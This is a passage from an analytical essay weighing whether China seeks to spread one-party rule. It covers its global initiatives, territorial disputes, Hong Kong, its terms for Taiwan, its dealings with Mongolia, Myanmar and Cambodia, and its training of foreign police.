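Charles Edel and David Shullman, two former US officials, take a position between Weiss's and that of Beckley and Brands. In *How China Exports Authoritarianism* (2021), they accept that Beijing does not seek ideological conformity or even advocate one-party rule. They think it wants influence and economic advantage, and that the way it gets them harms democracy.

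In a fragile democracy, the easiest partners for a Chinese state company are politicians and businesspeople who prefer to make deals in private. Chinese loans give them money that does not depend on satisfying voters or Western donors. Chinese equipment and training help them monitor opponents. Elections continue, but the press and the opposition can no longer hold anyone to account. Shullman had already told the commission that China could undermine democracy without any concerted effort to export its model. IRI, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, published the testimony in 2020.

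This account explains why Beijing works with such different governments. It also implies that the outcome depends heavily on the other country. In Kenya, the government and its Chinese partners planned the country's first coal-fired power station near the old town of Lamu, a World Heritage Site. According to Economy's testimony, activists won a court case that stopped it after seven years. Zambia is an even better test, because Edel and Shullman name it as a country where Chinese organisations helped a government with autocratic leanings monitor its citizens. A month before their article appeared, Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost an election and left office. Beijing kept working with Zambia under the winner, Hakainde Hichilema, whom Xi received in Beijing in 2023.

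Edel and Shullman suggest that it may not matter whether China is acting offensively or defensively if the damage is the same. That is true for a Zambian journalist under surveillance, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting what a stronger China would do. If autocracy spreads only as a by-product, Beijing should be content with a democracy that gives it contracts and diplomatic support. If Beijing aims to weaken democracy, it should keep trying to do so even after it has both.

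### The four global initiatives

Between 2021 and 2025, Xi launched four "global initiatives", which set out how Beijing thinks states should treat one another.

| Initiative | Launched | What Beijing asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Development | September 2021 | Put development first and cooperate on the UN's goals for 2030 |
| Security | April 2022 | Respect each state's choice of social system, settle disputes by dialogue and stop abusing unilateral sanctions |
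| Civilization | March 2023 | Accept different understandings of democracy and freedom, and do not impose values or models |
| Governance | September 2025 | Stay out of other states' domestic affairs and give developing countries more say in international bodies |

The first initiative is the least political. In *Global Development Initiative*, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang (2021), presented it as building on goals that UN members had already adopted. But when Xi launched it, he said that governments should protect human rights "through development", which puts roads and incomes ahead of elections and courts.

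Beijing goes further in its security initiative, in effect asking other governments to stop putting pressure on autocrats while it helps to train their police. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that countries' internal affairs "brook no external interference". It also criticises "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for one country applying its laws to people and companies elsewhere. A government that followed this advice would stop imposing its own sanctions on officials in Xinjiang and on generals who had seized power in Africa. The paper also offers to help train more police officers for developing countries.

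The Civilization Initiative gives that demand a cultural justification. In *Join Hands on the Path Towards Modernization*, Xi (2023) called democracy and freedom common aspirations of all peoples, but asked countries to appreciate how different civilisations understand them. The China Institute of International Studies (2026), a think-tank that thanked the foreign ministry for supporting its report, treats political systems as part of a civilisation and says no civilisation is superior to another. Calling one-party rule inferior to democracy then appears to insult Chinese civilisation. The institute also calls "democracy versus authoritarianism" a false narrative that certain countries have fabricated.

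In his 2023 speech, Xi offered to share the Party's experience of governing with foreign parties, so the initiative involves promoting Chinese practice. But he did not make anything conditional on their accepting it. The foreign minister, Wang (2025), in *Promoting Dialogue Among Civilizations to Build a Better World*, likewise asked for respect for the social systems that people in each country had chosen independently. Beijing does not explain how anyone could tell whether the people had really chosen their system, and if outsiders may not ask, whoever holds power can simply say that they did.

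In the *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that China wanted to overturn the existing order or build another one outside it. In June 2026 the government followed with a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (China's State Council Information Office, 2026). According to StratNews Global, Chinese officials claim support for the initiative from nearly 160 countries and international organisations, and more than 60 countries have joined its Group of Friends.

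Such support requires little of those governments, so it is weak evidence that they share China's views. According to *When the process matters more than the content*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), even Chinese diplomats had only a vague idea of what the security initiative contained when Xi first mentioned it, but they had to allude to it anyway. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambition and financial restraint.

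In the four initiatives, China asks democracies to stop judging it, as Weiss's account predicts, but doesn't ask them to become one-party states. However, Beijing's rule against such judgment covers every country, not only China. If most states adopted it, every autocrat would be safer from foreign pressure, including many whom China has no particular reason to protect.

### Do ties to China keep autocrats in power?

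Case studies cannot show whether China generally makes autocracies last longer, because researchers tend to choose cases where something went wrong. In *China, Autocratic Patron?* (2015), the political scientist Julia Bader tried to measure the effect across autocracies after the Cold War. She tested whether leaders stayed in power longer when they had more Chinese state visits, arms, aid projects, economic cooperation or trade. Only dependence on exports to China was associated with longer rule.

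That is hard to reconcile with a deliberate programme of support for autocrats, since state visits, arms and aid are the tools Beijing controls most directly. Trade fits the by-product account better, though the link may not be causal. Countries that depend on exports to China often sell oil or minerals, and that income can keep a ruler in office whoever buys them. Bader's data also predate Xi's rule and the wide spread of Chinese surveillance systems, so they cannot rule out a larger effect now.

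China may also weaken democracy, even without intending to, by giving rulers an alternative to Western money. Xiaojun Li's *Does Conditionality Still Work?* (2017) found that Western aid did less to encourage democracy in sub-Saharan Africa once Chinese assistance was available. A government that can borrow from Beijing has less reason to hold a fair election when a Western donor insists on one.

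Chinese aid does not seem to turn ordinary people against democracy. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), by Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler, compared Africans living near completed aid projects with those near projects still to come. Chinese aid did not appear to weaken their commitment to elections and other liberal values. The study measured opinions rather than whether governments survived, and a ruler with enough police may be able to stay in power without public support. Together, the three studies give some support to the idea that China indirectly helps autocrats, but little to the idea that it is persuading people to favor its political system.

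### Telling the two motives apart

Most of the conduct that Beckley and Brands list could come from a regime that only wanted to escape foreign judgement or from one that wanted fewer democracies in the world. Either regime would court votes at the UN, shield dictators from sanctions, advertise its own success and punish its critics, so more examples of the same kind will not show which motive the Party has.

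The predictions differ for a democracy that does not offend Beijing. Mongolia has held competitive elections since 1990. It borders China and sells most of its exports there, so Beijing has had the means and opportunity to undermine its political system. Beijing has punished Mongolia for receiving the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, but not for holding elections. China also lifted its main trade restrictions on Australia between 2023 and 2024, after a new government in Canberra softened its tone. Australia had kept both its political system and its alliance with the United States.

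Nepal is harder to interpret. Its two largest communist parties merged in 2018, and when the new party was about to split in December 2020, Beijing sent a senior official to Kathmandu to try to hold it together. Beijing would have had reason to do this whether it wanted to spread communism or wanted a stable, friendly neighbour on the border of Tibet. The Nepali communists had also come to power by winning an election.

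A loan or trade deal that required a government to cancel elections or ban the opposition would be much stronger evidence of expansion, as would secret Chinese funding for a party that planned to abolish elections. Beckley and Brands suggest that Beijing can make surveillance equipment a condition of a loan, which would be a step toward such a deal. But neither they nor Economy nor Edel and Shullman describe a case in which Beijing demanded an end to elections. The absence of such cases is only moderately reassuring, because an open demand would alarm other democracies whose markets China still needs.

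A defensive regime could also try to change other countries' political systems if its leaders decided that silencing foreign criticism no longer kept them safe. In late 2022, people in several Chinese cities and at dozens of universities protested against the government's covid restrictions, and Beijing dealt with the protests domestically. If a larger movement openly took South Korea's or Taiwan's democracy as its model, the Party would have more reason to see those democracies themselves as a threat.

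## What China has asked of weaker neighbours as its power grew

Nobody has seen the Party dominate other countries with no rival in its way, which makes its motives harder to judge, but two kinds of evidence can help. One is how China's demands changed as its economy grew from smaller than Italy's, for most of the 1990s, to second only to America's. If those demands grew too, further power would probably bring further demands. The other is how Beijing treats a few places where it already has the advantage. These include Hong Kong, which it governs, and Mongolia, Myanmar and Cambodia, which can rarely defy it for long.

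### Why realists expect a stronger China to want more

Realists explain foreign policy mainly by the balance of power, and many think a state's interests expand with its strength. John Mearsheimer made the best-known version of this argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that because no world government protects states from one another and no state can be certain what its rivals intend, each is safest when it dominates its own region and no rival dominates another. He thinks the oceans make it almost impossible to control the whole world. He expected a rich China, democratic or not, to try to push the American military out of Asia, much as the United States had pushed European powers out of the Americas.

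Fareed Zakaria argues in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that the United States, though already rich, took little territory overseas in the decades after its civil war because it had a weak presidency, a small bureaucracy and hardly any navy. It expanded in the 1890s, once the federal government could draw on the nation's wealth. By that argument, China should expand sooner than its income per person would suggest, because the Party can direct so much of the country's money and labour.

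Neither theory predicts how a hegemon will treat its neighbours' political systems. The United States dominated Central America for most of the twentieth century without requiring any one kind of government. It tolerated Costa Rica's democracy, supported the Somoza family's dictatorship in Nicaragua, and in 1954 helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, whom it thought too close to communists. Realism gives reason to expect that a stronger China would demand more deference and might remove the occasional government that refused, but not that it would campaign to spread one-party rule.

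Stevens (2025), in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command*, objects that realists rely too heavily on European history. The United States rose easily partly because France chose not to resist it. China faces an established power that intends to stay, rather as imperial Germany faced Britain. (A decisive AI lead would put China closer to the American position.) Stevens starts from the Party's survival and Chinese memories of foreign humiliation, but also concludes that Xi wants primacy in East Asia by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In 2013 Xi told Obama that the Pacific had room for two large countries. A year later he said that the people of Asia should run Asia's affairs. Even so, Stevens thinks no country is likely to adopt a system like the Party's this century.

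### Compromise on land, pressure at sea

China's land borders are the hardest case for the realists to explain. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China had settled 17 of them, and in most of the 17 it had offered large concessions, usually taking less than half of the contested land.

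| Kind of dispute | Disputes | China offered a compromise | Settled by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan | 3 | 0 | 2 |

China compromised in eight of these disputes during the 1990s, when its power was growing fast and several of its Central Asian neighbours had only just become independent. It settled for less than it would have if it had pressed every advantage. By Fravel's figures, it received about 22% of the land it disputed with Kazakhstan, 32% with Kyrgyzstan and 4% of the stretch of the Pamir mountains it disputed with Tajikistan.

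Fravel argues that the Party compromised out of fear. It did so most readily during the revolt in Tibet, after the failure of the Great Leap Forward, after the Tiananmen protests and during separatist violence in Xinjiang. It gave up claims to land in return for help with its troubles at home, such as a neighbour's agreement to seal its border against rebels or deny them refuge. In effect, these neighbours were deferring to Beijing on a core interest. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which both have Uyghur minorities, later restricted Uyghur political groups on their soil.

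The border treaties are therefore less reassuring about a dominant China than they look. If insecurity produced the compromises, a Party that felt secure would have less reason to offer them. But Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, found that most of China's uses of force in territorial disputes followed a decline in its bargaining power over the disputed land. Its leaders fought when they feared that their position was weakening, and a China with an overwhelming lead would seldom have that fear. Together the two studies suggest that a much stronger China would fight less often over territory and also concede less.

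China's two land borders that were still unsettled in 2005, with India and Bhutan, have since become more dangerous. In June 2020 a fight between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan valley killed at least 24 soldiers. China has also built villages on land that Bhutan claims, and in 2020 it claimed a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan that had not come up in the two countries' earlier border talks.

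China has hardly compromised at sea. The one concession in Fravel's count was an island that Mao's government handed to communist North Vietnam in 1957. China's claim in the South China Sea is older than the People's Republic, but its ability to act on the claim has grown greatly. In 1988 its navy killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands, and its first outposts in the Spratlys included huts on stilts. Between 2013 and 2015 China turned seven reefs into artificial islands covering about 13 square kilometres, three of them with runways for military aircraft. Xi said at the White House in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but within three years China had missiles on them. When an international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights in the sea had no legal basis, Beijing declared the ruling void.

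China did not enlarge this claim as it grew more powerful, but resisting it became riskier for its neighbours. In 2017 and again in 2018, Vietnam gave in to Chinese pressure and stopped the Spanish company Repsol from drilling off its coast. In March 2024 a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at a Philippine supply boat and injured several of its crew. China makes much the same demand of both countries, though Vietnam is a one-party state and the Philippines elects its government. It wants them to stop drilling, fishing and patrolling where it objects.

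Philippine security officials accused China of using online campaigns to help friendlier candidates in the May 2025 elections, which China denied. If they were right, China interfered in a democracy, but its effort to influence who won suggests that it did not want to end Philippine elections.

### Bases abroad and a longer list of core interests

In a defence white paper in 2000, China said that, as a matter of policy, it had no troops or bases in any foreign country. In August 2017 it opened a base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa. Its navy had been escorting merchant ships past Somali pirates since 2008 and needed somewhere to refuel its ships and rest its crews. This fits the realists' account. Chinese trade spread, the navy followed to protect it, and Beijing dropped a restraint it had advertised as proof of its good intentions. Djibouti's political system was not at stake. Its president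 had been in office since 1999, and he also rented land to the American, French and Japanese armed forces.

China paid for a new pier and dry dock at Ream, a naval base on Cambodia's coast. Chinese warships were there almost continuously from December 2023, and in April 2025 the two countries opened a joint support and training centre. Cambodia's constitution forbids foreign bases, and its government says Ream is not one. Two Japanese minesweepers docked there two weeks after the centre opened. China's overseas footholds are small compared with the more than one hundred overseas sites the United States uses, but China had none ten years ago.

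China's list of core interests has also grown. In the early 2000s Chinese officials used the phrase mainly for Taiwan, and then for Tibet and Xinjiang. Stevens reports that Beijing now explicitly includes the South China Sea, after denying this for years while Obama was president.

It is hard to say how far China's list of core interests extends. *Securing China's core interests* (Zeng, Xiao and Breslin, 2015) analysed 108 articles by Chinese scholars and found that the boundary between core interests and others was vague and movable. Government agencies had an incentive to describe their own work as core because the label could bring them money and power. People in the forestry sector, for example, used it for a scheme to turn farmland back into woodland. The vagueness may also suit China's leaders, since it gives them room to manoeuvre abroad without looking weak at home.

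These findings count against the claim by Kang and colleagues that China's aims are unambiguous. The 2011 list includes economic development, and because China trades worldwide, it can find a threat to its development almost anywhere. As its economy grows, the list can therefore cover more without China rewriting it.

China's demands on South Korea extended to its defence policy and alliances. In 2016 Seoul agreed to host an American missile-defence system whose radar, Beijing said, could see into China. Chinese inspectors closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided land for the system, and Chinese travel agents stopped selling group tours to South Korea. In October 2017 Seoul said it had no plans to add launchers, join an American missile-defence network or form a three-way alliance with Japan and the United States. China's demand had stayed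 the same even though South Koreans removed one president and elected another during the dispute. In the early 1990s China bought too little from South Korea to apply this kind of pressure.

### Hong Kong, where nobody could stop Beijing

Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997 under a treaty that promised to leave the city's way of life unchanged for 50 years. Beijing calls the arrangement "one country, two systems". For more than two decades Beijing tolerated opposition parties, a critical press and an annual vigil for the dead of Tiananmen. The city's government backed down after protests over a security bill in 2003 and a patriotic school curriculum in 2012. In 2019 huge crowds marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland, and months of clashes with the police followed.

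On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, with penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. The authorities have since used it to issue warrants for people living overseas. In January 2021 the police arrested more than 50 opposition politicians and activists over an unofficial primary election, and the courts eventually sent 45 people to prison for between four and ten years. Beijing then enlarged the legislature from 70 seats to 90, cut the number of directly elected seats from 35 to 20, and created a committee to vet every candidate. *Apple Daily*, the main opposition newspaper, closed in June 2021 after the authorities froze its assets, and in February 2026 a court sentenced its founder, Jimmy Lai, to 20 years in prison. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve itself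 in December 2025.

Hong Kong still differs from Shanghai. It has its own currency, common-law courts that foreign companies use for commercial disputes, and several legal parties, all acceptable to Beijing. But nobody who opposes the Communist Party can run for office, which in practice is close to one-party rule and would count as exporting China's political system if Hong Kong were a separate country.

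The protests explain the timing better than power alone does, because Beijing had sovereignty and a garrison in Hong Kong from the start. But Beijing also had less to lose by 2020, when Hong Kong's economy was less than 3% the size of the mainland's, down from almost a fifth in 1997. Fravel points out that the original promise to keep the city's institutions was not much of a concession, because China wanted the investment that came with them. By 2020 it needed that investment less and was more afraid of the opposition.

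### What Beijing has promised Taiwan

Deng devised "one country, two systems" with Taiwan in mind, and Beijing has hardened the terms as its power has grown. The State Council's first white paper on the subject, *The Taiwan Question and Reunification of China* (1993), said that after unification Taiwan would "run its own party, political, military, economic and financial affairs". Taiwan could keep its armed forces, and Beijing would send neither troops nor administrators. Socialism and capitalism would exist side by side "without one swallowing up the other". The paper did not mention elections, but Taiwan could have gone on holding them if it ran its own party politics.

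A second white paper, in 2000, offered Taiwan a "looser form" of Hong Kong's arrangement, according to MERICS, a German think-tank that studies China. The following year Qian Qichen, a vice-premier, promised that the mainland would not collect "a single cent of Taiwan's tax revenue". His speech appears in *After annexation*, a study by Australia's Lowy Institute of how China might govern the island.

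The third white paper came out in August 2022, days after Pelosi's visit to Taipei. The text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2022), still offers Taiwan a high degree of autonomy, but only "provided that China's sovereignty, security and development interests are guaranteed". It makes the two systems "subordinate to" the one country. It also says that Taiwanese who support reunification will be "the masters of the region", but contains nothing about the fate of everyone else, as a comparison of the three papers, also from the Lowy Institute, notes. The paper drops the promise that Taiwan would run its own party and political affairs. It also drops the pledge, made in both earlier papers, to send no troops or administrators, as Axios' *Beijing removes pledge not to send troops to Taiwan in new policy* (2022) reported.

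The paper says that growing strength gives Beijing "greater ability" to resolve the Taiwan question, noting that the mainland's economy was just over seven times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 and more than 22 times in 2021. It says that Beijing made "some appropriate improvements" in Hong Kong and calls the whole arrangement there "a resounding success".

Beijing's written terms for Taiwan are the clearest evidence that its demands rise with its power. It set them out three times in 29 years, and the last version was much the harshest. But other things changed over those years besides China's power. Most Taiwanese stopped thinking of themselves as Chinese, and many in Beijing concluded that the government had allowed Hong Kong too much autonomy. In 2019 Xi called for a separate "two systems" plan for Taiwan, but five years later Beijing had still not announced one. The German Marshall Fund's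 *Interpreting Xi Jinping’s “‘Two Systems’ Taiwan Plan”* (2024) reads his call as an implicit admission that the Hong Kong model suited Taiwan badly.

Since then state media have applied language used about Hong Kong to Taiwan. In October 2025 China's official news agency published three commentaries calling for "patriots governing Taiwan", according to Lingua Sinica's *Bullying Bylines*. Taiwan's government replied that in Hong Kong "patriots" had turned out to mean Party loyalists. A month later China Daily described a future Taiwan "administered by patriots".

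The most recent official statement came on 2 December 2026, after local elections in Taiwan. In Xinhua's *Mainland says changes in Taiwan political landscape cannot derail China's reunification* (2026), a Chinese government spokeswoman promised to respect the island's "existing social system and way of life" but said that nobody could use "so-called 'democracy'" as a pretext for separation. In 1993 the narrow phrase "social system" mainly meant capitalism, so Taiwan could keep its private companies, temples and property law and still lose its free elections.

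Chinese scholars have described in much more detail how Taiwan might be governed after annexation. *After annexation* draws on their writing from 2019 to 2025. Some propose loyalty pledges for officials, elections open only to patriots, real-name registration online and the quick passage of a security law like Hong Kong's. Zhou Yezhong, a law professor at Wuhan University, compared the task to dealing with Nazism in post-war Germany. About a third of Taiwanese voters, some 6.5 million people, identify with the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing considers separatist, so these loyalty tests could shut millions out of public life.

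None of this is official policy. The Lowy Institute treats it as the minimum that planners have in mind, since scholars cannot publish everything they know. But it may also overstate those plans, because some writers benefit from sounding tough. Zeng and colleagues quote an analyst at the Party's training school who complained that hawks were presenting minority views as China's grand strategy.

Milder ideas have circulated too. In August 2026 Ci-Ze Li, a Taiwanese academic, proposed on a mainland blog that Taiwan should keep democratic elections, final judicial authority and a locally controlled defence force after unification. In *Would Beijing Accept Taiwan on These Terms?*, Jia, Yuan and Wang (2026) doubt that such an open discussion appeared there by accident, though nobody has established who runs the blog. In November Xi urged peaceful unification without mentioning force, and Taipei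 rejected the appeal, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). In December the spokeswoman offered much less than Li had proposed.

### Mongolia, Myanmar and Cambodia

Mongolia belonged to the Qing empire, and Mao once expected it to rejoin China. The People's Republic recognised its independence instead, and in the border treaty of 1962 took only 29% of the disputed land. Mongolia was in a debt crisis when the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016. Beijing suspended talks on a loan of about $4 billion and put new fees on Mongolian goods crossing the border. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister expressed regret and said his government would not invite the Dalai Lama again.

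Mongolia needed money urgently and could export most of its minerals only through China, yet China asked it only to keep out the Dalai Lama. When Mongolians elected Khaltmaa Battulga as president in 2017, after a campaign full of hostility towards China, Beijing worked with him.

However, Mongolia is too culturally distant from China for its democracy to threaten the Party much. A Chinese-speaking democracy that Beijing did not claim would be a better test. Singapore comes closest, but the same party has governed it since 1959.

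In Myanmar, China has dealt with an elected government, the generals who overthrew it and rebels fighting the generals. Aung San Suu Kyi's government had welcomed Chinese investment, and China had no obvious reason to want it removed. When the army seized power in February 2021, Chinese state media called the coup a "major cabinet reshuffle", and China helped prevent the UN Security Council from condemning it. But China was slow to embrace the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, who did not visit China as Myanmar's ruler until November 2024.

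By 2023 China's main complaint about Myanmar was the criminal compounds near the border, where gangs ran online scams against Chinese victims under the protection of militias allied with Myanmar's army. That October three ethnic armies launched an offensive and promised to shut the compounds down. Most analysts think that China at least allowed the attack. The rebels kept advancing, and in the summer of 2024 they captured Lashio, where the army had one of its regional headquarters.

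When the junta appeared to be in danger of collapse, China changed sides. It closed border crossings, cut off electricity and other supplies to rebel territory, and reportedly detained a rebel commander. In April 2025 the rebels handed Lashio back to the army while Chinese monitors watched. Beijing then supported the election that the junta began in December 2025. Suu Kyi's party did not take part, and the army's party won.

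China wanted much the same from all of them: a quiet border, an end to the scams, and safety for the pipelines that carry oil and gas from Myanmar's coast to south-western China. It showed no interest in promoting one-party rule. But its intervention in 2024 supported the regime on a large scale, and may have saved a military government that many people in Myanmar were fighting to remove. Such support can prevent a country from getting a better political system even if the country never adopts China's.

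Cambodia is the closest example of a country becoming a one-party state with Chinese help. China armed the Khmer Rouge against Hun Sen's government throughout the 1980s, and in 1988 Hun Sen called China "the root of everything that was evil" in Cambodia. In 1997 he drove out his co-premier and closed Taiwan's office in Phnom Penh, and China soon became his most important backer. In December 2009 Cambodia deported 20 Uyghur asylum seekers to China. Xi, then vice-president, arrived within two days, and the governments signed agreements worth about $1.2 billion during his visit. In 2012, when Cambodia chaired ASEAN, it blocked any mention of the South China Sea disputes, and the foreign ministers failed for the first time to agree on a joint statement.

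Beyond this deference, Cambodia's own politics changed in November 2017, when its Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, which had won about 44% of the vote in local elections that June. The United States and the European Union withdrew their help for the 2018 general election. China provided equipment for it and praised Cambodia's efforts to protect its stability, and the ruling party won every seat. Chinese money made Western threats easier to ignore, but Hun Sen had been getting rid of rivals for decades, and no one has shown that Beijing asked him to ban the opposition. He would probably have done the same without China, perhaps more cautiously.

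Mongolia and Cambodia gave Beijing most of what it wanted quite quickly, and Myanmar's generals eventually acted against some of the scam compounds. These cases therefore cannot show how China would treat a government that kept refusing and had no American help.

### The tributary order and its critics

Some scholars look for that evidence in the centuries when no state in East Asia could match China. David Kang, lead author of *What Does China Want?*, studied this period in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). The rulers of Korea and Vietnam sent tribute to the emperor, acknowledged his higher rank and asked him to confirm their titles. In return they could trade with China, and they ran their own countries. Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: China's invasion of Vietnam in the early fifteenth century and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592.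 European states fought one another far more often. If Kang is right, a dominant China once settled for deference and kept the peace for most of five centuries.

The count leaves out most of China's fighting, which took place on the northern and western frontiers. Kang treats the peoples there separately because they did not share Chinese ideas about rank. Critics think the relevant evidence comes from those frontiers. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) found that Ming officials generally preferred to attack the Mongols when they were strong enough. Yuan-kang Wang's *Harmony and War* (2011) found the same pattern in two dynasties, which expanded when strong and made terms when weak. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Dzungar Mongols as a people and took the land that is now Xinjiang.

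The evidence from Vietnam is also mixed. In 1406 the Ming court said it was sending an army to restore a dynasty overthrown by a usurper. After winning, it said it could find no surviving heir, annexed the country under the name of an ancient Chinese province and ruled it for 20 years. In 1788 the Qing sent an army to restore a deposed Vietnamese king. Vietnam's new ruler defeated the army within months, and the Qing emperor soon accepted him as a tributary instead.

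The imperial court usually recognised whoever was in power, as Beijing does today. But an expedition to support a foreign ruler became a conquest once the court decided that the country had always been Chinese. Vietnam, Korea and Japan would not accept formal inferiority now, so the old order is a poor guide to the future. It does show that a dominant China can coexist with governments it did not choose, if it regards them as foreign.

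### Claimed territory and everywhere else

The same distinction explains most of Beijing's conduct now. It has remade politics in Hong Kong and offers Taiwan terms that increasingly resemble Hong Kong's. It has demanded specific actions from countries it does not claim, or helped their existing rulers.

China claims territory with voters in India as well as Taiwan. It says most of Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state of well over a million people, is part of Tibet. In 1960 it offered to settle for 26% of the land it disputed with India, which would have left that region Indian. Its claim has not changed since then, but it now demands more to settle. Its negotiators have demanded concessions in the region since the mid-1980s, and Beijing has published its own names for places in the state since 2017.

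Apart from the sanctuary in Bhutan, where a few thousand herders live, Beijing has not added an inhabited place to its formal claims in decades. In 2013, however, the *People's Daily* published an article questioning Japan's title to the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa and are home to more than a million people. State media returned to the subject in November 2025, during a quarrel with Japan over Taiwan. The argument rests on the islands' history as a kingdom that paid tribute to China, and would apply equally well to Korea. The Chinese government has made no such claim. If it did, that would be a more serious warning than another base like the one in Djibouti, because Beijing has insisted on remaking politics only in places it considers Chinese.

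## Training foreign officials and police

China also trains thousands of foreign officials every year in how it governs. This training can spread the Party's practices without threats, because the governments that send people usually want to learn what China teaches.

China began training officials from developing countries in 1981, as technical aid run jointly with the UN Development Programme. It started its own programme in 1998, and says it trained more than 200,000 people between 2013 and 2018. The Commerce Ministry pays for many of the courses out of the aid budget. Niva Yau, who studied the ministry's files for the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* (2024), found that Chinese embassies usually hear about a course three months ahead and choose whom to invite. The police attaché, for example, invites local police officers. A Chinese institution with ties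 to the government then teaches the course under contract.

How much trainees can use at home depends on the subject. A detective can immediately apply a new method of tracing drug shipments, and a riot commander can drill a new formation without parliament's approval. But an official who admires the Party's control over judges cannot copy it without changing the constitution or persuading people to ignore it.

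### What the police courses cover

*China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, counted 863 courses that China gave to police and other internal security forces between 2000 and 2025. At least 138 countries took part. The number of courses rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, fell sharply during the pandemic and has partly recovered since.

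Most courses bring 10 to 30 officers to a Chinese police college for up to three weeks of lectures. The courses begin with an introduction to China, its police and its progress since the reforms of the late 1970s. Trainees often receive a volume of Xi's speeches, and many courses include tai chi, calligraphy and a tour to see Chinese police technology in use.

The 138 countries include some whose involvement was very slight. Western European countries, Australia and New Zealand mostly sent one or two officers to study Chinese for a year so they could work with Chinese police. Another 24 countries sent officers only to courses shared with other countries.

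Greitens and colleagues sorted the courses by subject:

| Subject | Courses | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| General police work and management | 246 | 103 |
| Drugs, cybercrime and other crime | 172 | 77 |
| Tactics, forensics and language | 132 | 77 |
| Counterterrorism | 77 | 47 |
| Guarding events, railways and infrastructure | 65 | 32 |
| Immigration and borders | 57 | 59 |
| Public order and regime security | 53 | 32 |
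| International police cooperation | 41 | 76 |

Much of this training covers ordinary crime-fighting. More than half of the 172 crime courses dealt with drugs. One at Yunnan Police College in 2019 covered narcotics law, drug rehabilitation, the chemicals used to make drugs, and police drones. China benefits too, because drug traffickers and online scammers in South-East Asia prey on Chinese citizens. A democracy could use almost all of this material without becoming less democratic.

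Only about 6% of the courses fall under public order and regime security, and a few of those covered epidemics or natural disasters. But the real share of political training could be higher, because the largest category consists of courses with titles such as "policework" and very little detail in their descriptions, and training for some notorious units is listed under tactics.

Secrecy makes the content harder to judge. In 2022 an instructor at Xinjiang Police College wrote that some of the teaching was sensitive, that "anti-China forces" could exploit leaks, and that trainees should have to keep it confidential. Greitens and colleagues could verify 12,024 trainees and estimated a total of just over 20,000. Xi had promised in 2017 to train 20,000 in five years. In 2024 China's minister of public security said that 2,700 foreign officers had trained in China in the past year, about three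 times as many as the researchers could confirm. Either China keeps many courses secret or its police colleges miss their targets. Even 2,700 is only a fraction of what some other major powers train in a year, according to *How China Uses Police Assistance to Reshape Global Security*, a United States Institute of Peace interview with two researchers.

### Presidential guards, riot squads and village policing

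In the Central African Republic, Chinese police trained hundreds of members of the presidential guard to use firearms and blades, carry out special operations, interrogate people and protect important figures. This is very direct support for the regime, though Russia has provided more. Mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group trained the same unit, and President Faustin-Archange Touadéra has depended on them since 2018. It is unclear how much the Chinese training added.

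China's paramilitary police also trained Cuba's Black Berets, an interior ministry brigade, in 2008–2009, 2016 and 2021. The courses included sniper shooting, hand-to-hand combat and riot control. The United States imposed sanctions on the brigade in July 2021 for its part in suppressing that month's protests. Cuba had been a one-party state for about six decades by then, so the training did not create that system, though it could strengthen it.

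Bodyguard training is not necessarily authoritarian. China has also trained presidential guards in the Philippines, where voters choose the president and the guards must protect whoever wins. Such training does more political harm when the same unit also breaks up protests or arrests opponents.

The counterterrorism courses include more of the Party's own doctrine. In 2024 Xinjiang Police College taught Pakistani officers about intelligence, internet security and China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness", which included the mass detention of Uyghurs. China also lets each government decide who counts as a terrorist. It has given Myanmar counterterrorism courses since 2019, after accepting the army's claim that the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, are terrorists.

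China is teaching its policing methods to Solomon Islands, a country with competitive elections. A Chinese police team spent 190 days there in 2025, visiting more than 70 communities and 20 schools. It promoted the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method in which residents help the authorities watch their neighbourhood and settle disputes before they spread. The Party values it as a way to catch unrest early. Villagers might welcome help with burglaries and drunken fights, but a government could use the same network to learn who was organising against it. The Solomon Islands government also gets help from Australia, which in December 2024 promised it A$190 million for its police.

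China is also making this kind of contact more permanent. It built a police academy in Samoa that opened in 2024, and is building a centre in Fujian province for officers from Pacific island countries. In October 2026 the Strauss Center at the University of Texas publicised research that also identified Chinese-built police training facilities in Nepal, Uzbekistan and Costa Rica. Costa Rica is one of Latin America's most stable democracies, so accepting a Chinese-built facility does not commit a country to China's political system.

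### What governments sign

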